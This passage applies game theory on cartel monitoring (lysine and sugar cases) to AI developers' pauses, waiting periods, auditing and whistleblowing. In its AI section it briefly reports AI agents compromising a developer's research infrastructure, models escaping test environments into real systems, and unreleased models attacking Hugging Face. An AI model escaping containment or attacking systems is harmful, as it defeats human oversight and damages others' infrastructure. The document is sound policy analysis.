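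A downward movement is twice as likely when one player cheats. If players punish single movements, the formula for bad news gives a best payoff of 15 − 5/(2 − 1), or 10 points each. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that no public strategies give the two players a higher total. Some students saw the signal only every 15 seconds, in batches of 100 periods. In theory, this delay lets players earn more than 14.5 points each.

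In practice, the delay lowered the rate of cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 56 percent, and also lowered average earnings. An earlier pilot with 66 subjects and somewhat different rules had given the same result. Among pairs who made the same choices in the first period, the delay had no significant effect, so it seems mainly to have discouraged students from cooperating at the start. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that people benefit from frequent feedback in ways that the theory leaves out.

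Communication again raised cooperation, by about 11 percentage points, although the students could only fill in numbers for how much of the time they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to a signal above or below some level. Students who could communicate and saw the signal immediately earned significantly more than 10 points each, which is more than public strategies allow.

Slow human reflexes do not seem to explain that surplus. Nobody can respond within 0.15 seconds, so players in a fast game are in effect bound to their choices for several periods, which in theory helps them. But when Evdokimov and Rahman slowed the game to one second per period and kept earnings per second the same, behavior did not change significantly.

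These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which describes the most that players could achieve. But they are evidence against using it to predict how people will behave when the speed of their decisions or information changes. In both experiments with noisy signals, the chance to communicate had a clearer effect than the speed of decisions or information. Bigoni and colleagues propose an experiment that compares good news with bad news.

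### The lysine cartel

Sannikov and Skrzypacz give the example of a struggling cartel in the market for lysine, a feed additive. The producers were Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States, Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan, and Sewon and Cheil of South Korea. By their account, the cartel first tried to maintain a target price and failed because nobody could tell who was undercutting it. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed ADM for low prices. ADM was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The members then began to collect sales figures for each company every month. These figures arrived in monthly batches and showed who had sold too much, so two of the three conditions for the impossibility result no longer held.

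The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000 relating to a proceeding* (2001) reconstructs the cartel's meetings in detail, and its account is consistent with this reading. In June 1992, ADM and the two Japanese producers met in Mexico and agreed on prices, but they could not agree on how much each company should sell. Prices then rose in the United States and Europe but not everywhere, and the producers blamed one another. By the end of November, ADM was offering very low prices. The producers believed that the lack of an agreement on volumes had helped bring low prices back.

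The companies agreed on sales quotas in Tokyo in December 1993. For 1994, ADM was allowed 67,000 tonnes plus a share of market growth, Ajinomoto 84,000 tonnes, Kyowa 46,000, and Sewon either 34,000 or 37,000, depending on an audit of its rivals' past sales. Each company was to report its sales to Ajinomoto every month. Cheil joined the scheme in March 1994. At meetings every few months, the members compared the reports with the quotas. In May 1994 Ajinomoto told Sewon that it was selling too much and would have to buy the excess from the other companies at the end of the year. Transfers of this kind can sustain collusion in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model. In January 1995 the members reviewed the previous year and found that every company had stayed fairly close to its quota.

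Several details in the decision fit this explanation less well. The members could sometimes identify a cheat before they had monthly figures. In March 1991 the Japanese producers complained that Sewon was selling below the agreed European price, and in November 1992 ADM and Ajinomoto discussed selling more in Korea "so that Sewon will behave elsewhere". The collapse at the end of 1992 also had another possible cause, since an FBI search at ADM had just cut off its contact with the other members.

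Prices did not rise either once the reports began. The European price fell from about 5.00 German marks per kilogram in December 1993, before the first report, to below 4.70 by June 1994 and between 4.40 and 4.50 by December. A flood on the Mississippi in the summer of 1993, which destroyed the American soybean crop, may have caused much of the earlier increase. Soybeans are a natural source of lysine, so a high soybean price raises demand for the synthetic product. In 1994 soybean meal was cheap again, and a weak dollar made imports from the United States attractive. The new system may have kept prices from falling further, but the price record alone is not enough to show that it worked better than the old one.

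Monthly figures also left the members with problems that the theory of monitoring does not cover. Each company reported its own figures, and when Sewon asked for an independent audit, the others insisted on using their own accountants. The members could all see how much Sewon sold, but they disagreed about how much it was entitled to sell. In August 1994 Sewon demanded a quota of 50,000 tonnes for the next year and withdrew from the volume scheme. ADM threatened to punish Sewon alone by increasing its own sales in Korea from 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, and also to force down the world price. Sewon agreed to go on reporting its sales, but by April 1995 it was again above the share that the others had assigned to it.

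Between 1992 and 1994 the lysine cartel introduced quotas, sales figures for each company, monthly reporting, repayment by purchases and regular meetings. Any of these could have made collusion easier, and the theory gives reasons to expect that most of them would. The lysine producers never tried relying on the market price alone while seeing it only once a month, so their record can't separate the effect of slower information from the effect of being able to identify which company cheated.

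### Contract rules in the sugar trade

Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, the trade association of the American sugar refiners' cartel. The Institute made refiners adopt uniform business practices so that secret price cuts would be easier to recognize. It did not fix prices or output. Sannikov and Skrzypacz add that strict rules on contracts with customers limited how freely a refiner could respond to new information, and that the cartel investigated suspected cheating in secret.

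A uniform contract thus made cheating more visible and restricted a refiner's choices. The refiners also used weekly meetings to settle what the rules meant and whether a member had broken them. According to the theory, each of these three changes could have played a role, but we cannot tell from the Institute's success which of them mattered.

The sugar refiners' response to cheating is harder to reconcile with price-war models. According to Genesove and Mullin, some refiners cheated and the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, nobody cheats and price wars break out anyway. Rahman offers one possible explanation for unpunished cheating. Under secret monitoring, a mediator occasionally tells a firm to overproduce, so apparent cheating can be part of the scheme. But lawyers for accused firms cite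 the same behavior as proof that a cartel was ineffective, and we can't tell who is right from the behavior alone. In the sugar case, the refiners' discussions of whether someone had cheated suggest real violations rather than secret instructions.

### Trade associations and other third parties

Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx (2012) reviewed the European Commission's 22 major decisions on industrial-product cartels from 2000 to 2005. Rahman reports that at least half of the cases involved trade associations or other outside facilitators, and takes this as evidence of infrequent coordination.

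The count of third-party facilitators would include trade associations that played very different roles. ADM told its lysine partners that, in the citric acid market, it reported its sales every month to a trade association and Swiss accountants audited the figures once a year. This arrangement is close to the neutral collector of information in the theory. In the lysine cartel, a competitor collected the figures, and the producers used a European trade association mainly as cover, with false agendas and secret meetings in hotel suites.

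Not every cartel delayed its information. The Joint Executive Committee, the 1880s railroad cartel that inspired Green and Porter's model, published statistics every week, as Evdokimov and Rahman point out. These included each member's market share, according to Sannikov and Skrzypacz. Firms that can see which member exceeded its share do not need to wait for a long record of anonymous prices, so weekly figures are consistent with the theory. They also suggest that cartels may care more about identifying the cheat than about delaying information.

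All these cases are cartels that were discovered, and Harrington (2006) notes in *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path* that this limits the whole body of evidence. Meetings, sales reports and trade associations leave documents. Firms that colluded without these facilitators would be harder to convict, and firms that tried to collude and failed within weeks would seldom appear in the records. A count of 22 convicted cartels therefore cannot show that facilitators make collusion more likely to succeed.

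Recent work compares cartels with one another, which is a better test of whether monitoring matters. Sales by firms outside a cartel make it harder for members to tell whether one of their own has cheated. *Monopolization Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that driving out such a firm both removes a competitor and makes secret cheating harder. The second benefit matters most to cartels whose members still secretly compete with one another. If only the first mattered, the most unified cartels would be expected to attack outsiders most often. *Dominant-Firm Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the cartels most likely to do so are those whose monitoring suffers from the outsiders' presence. However, this prediction concerns how clearly members can observe one another, not how quickly they can act.

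## Do AI developers meet the conditions under which restraint collapses?

Companies that develop advanced AI face a choice like that of the colluding firms. Each may prefer that everyone train stronger models more slowly, because this leaves more time for safety research, but a company that slows down alone could lose its lead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who discussed this problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

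None of these statements is a binding promise. But suppose developers did promise to slow or pause training as long as their rivals did the same. Restraint would then take the place of collusion, and cheating would mean training in secret. The developers would meet one of the theorem's three conditions, because they can change course quickly. They would mostly not meet the other two, because public news about AI tends to arrive in sudden events and to name the developer. The theorem therefore does not imply that their restraint must collapse. The greater danger for them is that a secret lead can grow before anyone discovers it. (The models of AI restraint discussed below do not use the 2007 theorem. The comparison with its conditions is this reference's own.)

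### Fast decisions and slow ones

Developers cannot build data centers quickly because they need land, chips and electricity. A large training run can also occupy a developer's chips for weeks or months. Outsiders can often watch data centers being built.

Neither of these slow decisions holds a developer to a pause. A developer can stop a long training run on any day. A data center limits how much a developer can train, but a developer that has paused is far below that limit. In the market with two firms, a capacity limit supported collusion only because one firm was already producing at the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides the same chips among serving customers, making models more capable, and doing safety research. Such a developer could break a pause by moving chips to making models more capable, without building anything.

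OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can move chips between models. On July 20, 2026, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it tightened security for Astra, an unreleased model that might have had critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

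These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent (own calculation). So OpenAI moved more than half of one program's computing power within a week. A developer that wanted to break a pause could presumably move chips in the other direction about as fast.

AI agents may further shorten the time between decisions. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures use by what the agents' work would cost at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They also succeed in 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail at three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale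 up, pause or release a model, so the agents speed up the work around these decisions more than the decisions themselves.

A developer may be able to start training at once, but a day of training adds little to a model's abilities. The theorem could still apply, because collusion also fails in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market with slowly adjusting prices, where a short burst of extra output hardly moves the price. The developer can still reconsider its decision every day, which is the condition that matters here.

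### What rivals see, and when

The most accurate public evidence about a developer's progress comes from the models it releases. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into an index of capability. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by about 14 points per year, so this interval covers less than three months of progress. Rivals can therefore judge a released model's capability fairly precisely.

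They know much less about models that a developer keeps to itself. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that its staff were making heavy use of "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

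Outsiders sometimes learn that an unreleased model exists from what it does. Mills cites an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders can tell from such events that a powerful model exists, but not when its training began or whether that training has ended.

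Restraint can be just as hard to see. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. A rival could not have matched this delay without knowing about it. Delaying a release is more visible, but it does not necessarily slow training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI publicly slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed certain safeguards. Rivals could compare these announcements, but could not learn from them how much either company was training.

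OpenAI published its figures on chip use on September 6, seven weeks after the July shutdown and a month after the August restrictions. An outsider measuring only total chip use for reinforcement learning would have seen almost no change in August, although work on the most advanced model had fallen by more than half. A secret program could be just as hard to detect this way if a developer moved chips to it from other work.

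Developers also choose much of what others learn about them. In the two-firm market, extra output lowers the price whether or not the firm wants its rival to know, but a developer that breaks a pause can keep the new model inside the company and publish nothing. The lysine producers had a similar problem when each reported its own sales and they could not agree on an independent audit.

### Sudden news that names the developer

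Much of this evidence is closer to Poisson information than to the continuous price in the theorem. Models are released on specific dates, and a proof or a cyberattack can change rivals' beliefs overnight. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026).

If developers had agreed to a pause, a surprising new capability would be bad news, because it would be more likely to appear if somebody were still training. It would not be proof, since developers can also find better ways to use models they already have. Suppose such surprises occur once every two years when everyone complies and three times a year when one developer cheats. The formula for sudden bad news then applies with a ratio of 6. If cooperation and the gain from cheating are each worth 1, developers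 can keep 0.8 of the value of cooperation, however quickly they can change course. If surprises occur once a year under compliance and only twice a year under cheating, developers keep nothing. (Own calculation, which assumes that a cheat gains nothing more once its rivals respond.)

Some news about AI does arrive gradually. Rivals may track a developer's hiring, its electricity use, or rumors among researchers. Each piece contains little information, so developers that relied on such news would be closer to the firms in the theorem, which see only a continuous noisy price.

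Most of this news also concerns a particular company, so the third condition usually fails. The rental price of AI chips, by contrast, would reflect only total activity. It would rise if any developer trained more, but it would not show which one. Developers that monitored a pause only through this price would be in nearly the same position as the two firms that see only the price of their product. An attack by an AI system of unknown origin would also not show which developer had cheated.

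In theory, firms that know who cheated can make the cheater compensate the others instead of starting a price war, as the lysine producers tried to do. But AI developers have no established way to compensate each other for a broken pause, and a developer that has gained a decisive lead may have little reason to pay. The easiest response is for the others to resume training, which harms every developer because it exposes them all to the risks that the pause was meant to reduce.

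### Why late evidence hurts in a race

Late information helps the two firms collude, but it may not make restraint easier for developers that can change course every day and learn about each other only every few months. A developer that trains in secret still has the stronger model after its rivals find out, whereas extra output gives a cheating firm no lasting advantage.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this advantage. Two companies choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed s, which is slower than full speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that would end both companies' profits. If both companies pace themselves, advancing exactly as fast as safety research, they face no risk.

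Developing at full speed raises a company's own profit at a yearly rate k and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate h. If both companies race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate k − h. If both pace themselves to match safety research, which advances at a fraction s of full speed, their profits grow at only s(k − h). If k is 40 percent, h is 20 percent and s is one half, profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster when both race than when both pace themselves. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety research. If that rate is below 10 percent a year, the companies cannot sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing even if the other raced too.

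At higher rates, the companies can sustain cooperation if each sees the other's progress immediately, although racing also remains an equilibrium at rates up to 20 percent. Cooperation can survive here even though the companies can act at any moment, because they see each other's progress without noise.

Now suppose each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay d, when the rival puts its new model to use. Profits and risk also change only then. A cheat can race for the whole delay before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − s)d. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up while the cheat is also moving at full speed. With the numbers above, a delay of one year gives the cheat a permanent lead of half a year of full-speed development, which keeps its profit about 10 percent higher than if the rival had kept up.

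With a constant disaster rate λ, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

B(d) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−ad),

where a = r − k + hs + λ, b = r − k + h + λ, and r is the discount rate. All values are multiples of the current yearly profit. If the rival responds immediately, cheating is worth 1/b, the value of a race that both companies start together. As the delay grows, its value rises towards 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. The companies can sustain pacing as long as this does not exceed the value of pacing, which is 1/[r − s(k − h)].

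The table shows the longest delay at which they can do so with a discount rate of 30 percent a year. (Own calculation.)

| Disaster rate during a race | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 9% a year | Pacing fails without any delay |
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | About 3 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any delay |

Delay does no harm in the last row because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never responds. A developer that slows down may reduce the risk of a disaster that would also ruin its own business, which gives it a private reason for restraint that colluding firms lack. This reason only applies if developers believe in the risk, and their estimates of it may differ.

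The rival in this model sees the cheat's exact progress once the delay is over, so waiting longer never improves its evidence. Real developers may have to wait because their evidence is noisy. Suppose that rivals estimate a data center's electricity use every week and that secret training raises the estimate by half a standard deviation. To detect a cheat with 90 percent probability while falsely accusing an honest developer only 1 percent of the time, they would have to average about 52 weekly estimates, and the cheat would have trained for a year by then. If secret training raised the estimate by a full standard deviation, 13 weeks would be enough. Both figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the weekly errors are independent.

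This problem can get worse the longer a pause lasts. Gan studies two rival countries that freeze their most advanced AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the worked example. A country that starts six months behind and breaks the pause at the outset needs 12 months to reach the frozen level. If it waits two years before cheating, its added computing power cuts this to 5.7 months. The other country therefore has less and less time to respond, even though the visible gap has not changed. In this example, a voluntary agreement can last until month 18.9, when the trailing country could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperation.

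The same delay can also hide more progress as AI improves. Gan illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which better models speed up AI research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first three months account for about 4 percent of that progress (own calculation), and the last three for about half. A three-month delay in detecting a cheat might therefore be tolerable early on but disastrous later.

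### One prize, few rounds and impatient players

The threat of lost future profit deters a firm from cheating only if the firm still has something to lose when its rivals respond. Rivals might be unable to punish a developer that had already used a secret lead to gain lasting control of the market or to build AI that none of them could match.

Suppose that a developer earns one unit of profit a year while everyone cooperates. With a discount rate of 10 percent, permanent cooperation is worth 10. If a successful secret program wins a prize worth 30, and a developer that is caught loses everything, cheating pays when its chance of success is above one third. No rival can raise the penalty above the value of what the developer stands to lose. With a discount rate of 30 percent, cooperation is worth only about 3.3, and a chance of success above one ninth is enough. (Own calculation, for a prize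 that the winner receives at once.)

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) presents a repeated game with such a prize. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development pays more in that round whatever the other company does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice makes the company more likely to lose all its earnings and the prize when the race ends. This risk is private, unlike the shared disaster in the models by Fudenberg and Koh.

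When there are few rounds, competitors have little time to gather evidence or recover from a mistake. In the example market, firms that set output once a year could accept a false alarm about every thirty years. In September 2026, OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If rivals received reports every six months, they would see only three before that date, so they could not wait for a long statistical record. If they mistakenly ended a pause, the race might be over before they could restore trust. A known final round would also weaken the threat of retaliation in all the rounds before it. However, the number of rounds is uncertain, and competition between developers may continue long after any one milestone.

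Commercial pressure may make developers less patient. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to reassure governments about safety while preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fortune (2026), covering a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month, reported a warning that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These accounts suggest that developers give considerable weight to the near future, though they don't provide a discount rate.

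Impatience can matter a lot in Fudenberg and Koh's model with delayed information. With a disaster rate of 12 percent, raising the discount rate from 30 to 60 percent cuts the longest tolerable delay from 13 months to 5 (own calculation). But in the two-firm market, greater patience hardly helps once the firms can change output every day.

### Waiting for the other to stop

The theorem's account of how players react to each other applies to AI developers better than its conclusion does. When two firms agree to ignore early prices, each expects the other to help prevent a price war, so each restricts its own output too little. *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar problem between AI developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. Once the risk of disaster is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each immediately sees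 the other stop, the technology does not pass a certain point in any equilibrium, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow.

If a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, it may keep going while it waits for the news. When delays are long, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. When delays are short enough, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second. Under a further condition on payoffs, the resulting extra development is at most proportional to the average delay.

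However, the companies may also fear that their rival is of a type that never stops. If they trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because each company loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping at once is an equilibrium again. The reason differs from the one in the 2007 theorem, since there is no noise here to average out, but in both cases the ability to respond to a rival tempts each player to leave the restraint to the other.

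The same temptation would weaken an informal agreement to pause training until the next review. Developers that could move their chips within a week would keep reacting to rumors and releases in the meantime. One that suspected a rival of training in secret might resume training before the review to avoid falling too far behind. Its rival would have the same reason to start early, even if neither had planned to cheat.

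## Could fixed waiting periods and outside inspection make AI developers' restraint enforceable?

Most of AI developers' promises of restraint so far have not been legally binding. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but took on no new legal duties. President Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that broke such a promise would mainly have to fear its rivals' reaction, as a cheating firm does in the 2007 theorem. Outside inspection could give those rivals much better evidence of a breach. Waiting periods would do little by themselves, but they would give inspectors something definite to check.

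### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another.

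A waiting period resembles a longer period in the two-firm market, but it constrains a developer much less. A firm in that market cannot change its output until the period ends, while a waiting developer can still train other models, move chips between projects and do research with the models it already uses. Because that research would continue, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect only a modest effect on the arrival of superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent.

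Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this a substantial delay because leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But because Anthropic's other research continues, Lifland estimates from a model that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. A developer can therefore delay one training run for a long time and give up little.

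The longer a required wait is, the more tempting it is to break the rule. Suppose two developers are level and one secretly ignores the rule from the start. By Gould and Bostock's estimates, the cheater would reach superintelligence about five weeks before its rival under a 14-day rule and about four months before it under a 60-day rule. This inference assumes that the cheater's lead equals the delay the rule causes for a developer that complies. Four months is about the usual gap between the leading developers. A longer wait gives more time for safety work but also requires better inspection.

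Without inspection, each developer would have a reason to shorten its own wait in secret. The two firms in the theorem have the same problem when they choose their period length privately, because each then picks the shortest one. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could check the wait:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage.
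2. It sends the auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights (the numbers that make up the model).
3. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

The fixed waiting period could start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor never needs to hold the model. If inspectors later find a model in use inside the company, they can compute its hash and look up the filing date. Early use can then be dated and traced to one developer, which makes it much more like sudden bad news than a noisy price.

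The developer may keep training during the wait. annawang argues that if the rule also stopped training, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor can allow early use of one checkpoint in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

A developer can evade this rule in two ways. It can fail to file a checkpoint, which the auditor will not notice unless someone looks inside the company. It can also claim that a new model is not substantially more capable than the last one, which would exempt the model. The proposal includes a penalty if that claim later turns out to be wrong, but doesn't specify how large the penalty should be.

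### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone therefore has to inspect developers from the inside. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for every leading developer to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. He described this as the key step for verifying any promise about pace and compared it to bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman answered that OpenAI would do the same, according to Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. By the end of November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

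Evaluators would change two of the theorem's conditions. Each finding concerns one developer, so a rival would know whom to blame. Evaluators can also observe the developer's actions directly, whereas the mediator in Rahman's theory saw only the same public signal as the players. The Straits Times reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Rivals could hardly have learned this from released models.

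The White House accord would not necessarily produce such evidence. Its outside auditors assess whether a company's safety controls work. A company could pass that audit while training as fast as it can, so an audit to verify a pause would also have to cover training and internal use. Rivals would also need to hear the result, since an evaluator who reports only to the company's board may improve safety there but cannot reassure anyone else.

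How reliable would the evaluators have to be? Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that pace themselves gives a rough answer. Take the earlier numbers, with a discount rate of 30 percent and a disaster rate of 12 percent a year during a race. Profits grow by 10 percent a year while both companies pace themselves, so the net rate at which they discount the profits from pacing is only 20 percent. Suppose that evaluators discover secret work at a random time, and that any report of a breach, true or false, makes both companies race for good. If false reports arrive at a rate of f a year, the companies lose a share f/(0.2 + f) of what pacing would gain them over racing. Pacing then survives only if evaluators find real breaches at a rate of at least 0.88 + 4f a year. The table gives the results for several values of f. (Own calculation.)

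| False reports of a breach | Share of the gain from pacing lost | Longest average time to find a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 14 months |
| Once in 20 years | 20% | 11 months |
| Once in 10 years | 33% | 9 months |
| Once in 2 years | 71% | 4 months |

If evaluators never accused an innocent company, a 7 percent chance each month of finding secret work would be enough. Evaluators with employee-level access could plausibly achieve this, at least for work on the company's own premises. False reports end cooperation even when nobody has cheated, and they make cheating more attractive because the cheat has less to lose. Developers should therefore let evaluators investigate a suspicion before anyone resumes training. The time this takes matters less than it would in a market with many quick moves, provided that the evaluators have real access.

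Checks on computing hardware could catch work that evaluators never see. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied rules for work that uses thousands of advanced chips and found that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent verification methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The hardware would also have to distinguish between uses of chips, because a meter on total use would have missed OpenAI's cutback on Astra-class models in August 2026.

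Lifland favors a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research. He prefers it to rules that block a model once it reaches a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over such judgments. In the theorem's terms, a cap would replace a noisy judgment about danger with a quantity that inspectors can measure. Inspectors would still have to separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

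### Reports, whistleblowers and early access

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rules requiring leading developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. The rules include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release.

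Infrequent reports help colluding firms but can hurt developers in a race. A developer that starts secret training the day after a report has almost six months before the next one. In the model above, that delay would be tolerable at a disaster rate of 12 percent a year but barely tolerable at 11 percent. The 15-day rule would not shorten the delay, because it covers security incidents, and a secret training run that goes smoothly would not count as a security incident.

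Whistleblowers could report a breach at any time, and Anthropic's proposal would protect them. If 200 people know about a secret program and each has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, we calculate that the first report arrives after about six months on average. If only 20 people know, it takes about five years. AI agents are taking over more of the research at leading companies, so a secret program may involve fewer and fewer people who could report it. Whistleblowing is therefore probably a better safeguard now than it will be later. A disgruntled employee may also be mistaken or lie, which is another reason to have evaluators check a report before rivals act on it.

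An executive order of June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, asked developers to give the US government voluntary access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. This access comes too late to help enforce a pause, because a developer may already have used the model internally for months, and it need not share models it never plans to release. The government also learns more than rival developers do. It could tell them whether a developer had complied, but the order was not written for that purpose. A blueprint that one developer published the day after the order comes closer to serving it. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, the blueprint would strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and have it measure recursive self-improvement.

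In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders but no chief executive. The letter did not commit any company to slow down, but it asked for tools that would make a later commitment credible.

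### When a rival goes ahead

Developers have also written down what they might do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

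These clauses concern safeguards more than the speed of training, but they work like the trigger price in a cartel. OpenAI's trigger is a release, which everyone can see, so the company would seldom be wrong about whether it had happened. It might still misjudge the rival's safeguards, and it would miss a dangerous model that the rival did not release. Anthropic's trigger included models that a rival was about to build. That could give earlier warning, but a forecast about a rival's secret research is much more likely to be wrong.

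If one company lowers its safeguards because it misread a rival, the rival then has real evidence that a competitor has become less careful, and may lower its own. OpenAI's clause limited this risk by requiring the company to announce the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival that had prompted it. If both companies followed this last condition, neither could use the other's response as a reason to go lower still. A similar clause for a pause would let a developer speed up only as much as needed to keep up with rivals, and would state what evidence would make it slow down again.

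### What a law could add

Unlike a cartel, AI developers could ask for a law to enforce their restraint. The theorem applies to promises that the players must enforce themselves, so it does not generally limit what a government with inspectors can do.

A fine works like the payments to a third party that Sannikov and Skrzypacz considered, since no rival gains from it. Suppose that breaking a waiting rule once is worth $1 billion to a developer, and that a review has an 80 percent chance of catching a breach and a 1 percent chance of wrongly finding one when the developer is innocent. A fine of about $1.27 billion would then deter the breach, and it would cost an innocent developer about $13 million per review on average. (These figures are this report's own calculation.) With good evidence, the law does not need the extremely large payments that the two firms would need if they saw only a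 daily price.

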